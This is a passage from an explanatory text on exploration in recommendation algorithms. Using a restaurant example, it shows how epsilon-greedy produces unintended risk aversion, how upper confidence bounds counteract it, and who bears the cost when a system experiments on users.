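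The formula also leaves much of the exploration in place. It makes fewer choices random, but for the rest the system still picks the document with the highest upper confidence bound, which favours documents it knows little about. A designer who wants real caution before a meeting would also have to reduce this bonus for uncertainty. In the restaurant example, the system could add one standard deviation on an ordinary evening, add nothing before an anniversary, and subtract something if a bad dinner would do unusual harm that the points don't include.

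### Caution that nobody chose

Random exploration with the epsilon-greedy method also tends to steer recommendations away from options whose results vary, even though the method contains no penalty for risk. Epsilon-greedy recommends the option with the best average so far, except for a small share ε of choices that it makes at random.

Suppose A is always worth 70, and each dinner at B is worth 50 or 100 with equal chances, so B is better by 5 points on average. A system that makes no random choices visits B first and keeps going until B's average falls below 70. Half the time, the first dinner is worth 50 and the system leaves at once. In another quarter of cases, later bad dinners pull the average below 70. The system therefore permanently abandons the better restaurant 75% of the time.

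The cause is that the system corrects overestimates of B but not underestimates. If early luck makes B look too good, the system keeps choosing B and later results correct the estimate, but if early luck makes B look too bad, the system avoids B and the error remains. A doesn't have this problem because its results don't vary.

Random choices correct this slowly. Suppose B is worth 50 or 90, with the same average as A, and the system picks between the two at random for 10% of dinners. It then chooses B for 95% of dinners while B's estimated average is higher than A's, and for 5% while it is lower. If half of the visits to B happen while its estimated average is lower, those visits are spread over 19 times as many dinners as the other half. Overall, the diner eats at B less than 10% of the time, although the two restaurants are equally good on average.

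Many systems reduce ε over time, which makes recovery even slower. If the chance of a random choice is 1 divided by the number of dinners so far, a system that picks B only at random will try it again only about four times in the first 1,000 dinners.

The result affects adventurous and cautious diners equally, so although it looks like risk aversion, it doesn't come from their preferences. If the designer also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, that puts B at a second disadvantage. Upper confidence bounds counteract the effect because B's uncertainty bonus grows while the system isn't recommending it, until the system tries B again.

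### Who pays for the exploration

A single diner who eats out often both bears the loss from exploration and benefits from it, but when a system learns from many people, the loss and the benefit can fall on different people. Suppose 1,000 diners each eat out once, and B again has an average of 65 and an uncertain true value. The first diner loses 5 points on average by going to B, and each of the other 999 gains 5.7. The total benefit is large, but every diner would prefer somebody else to go first.

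A system that sends the first diner to B and calls it the best choice for them misleads that person for the sake of others. It could instead tell the diner that B is new and little known, and offer a discount worth at least 5 points. It could also look for people who enjoy trying new places, since they give up less by going. Showing A and B together leaves the decision to the diner, though the system learns little about B if everyone picks A. If the system recommended medical treatments instead of restaurants, the first patients could suffer lasting harm, so they would need to know they were taking part in an experiment and be free to refuse.

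Avoiding exploration also does harm, but to different people. A good new restaurant may close because no system ever recommends it, and diners with unusual tastes keep getting recommendations that suit the majority. Xu and colleagues suggest asking more questions of people whose answers don't fit the usual patterns. Those people would probably get better recommendations, but they would have to do more work than everyone else.
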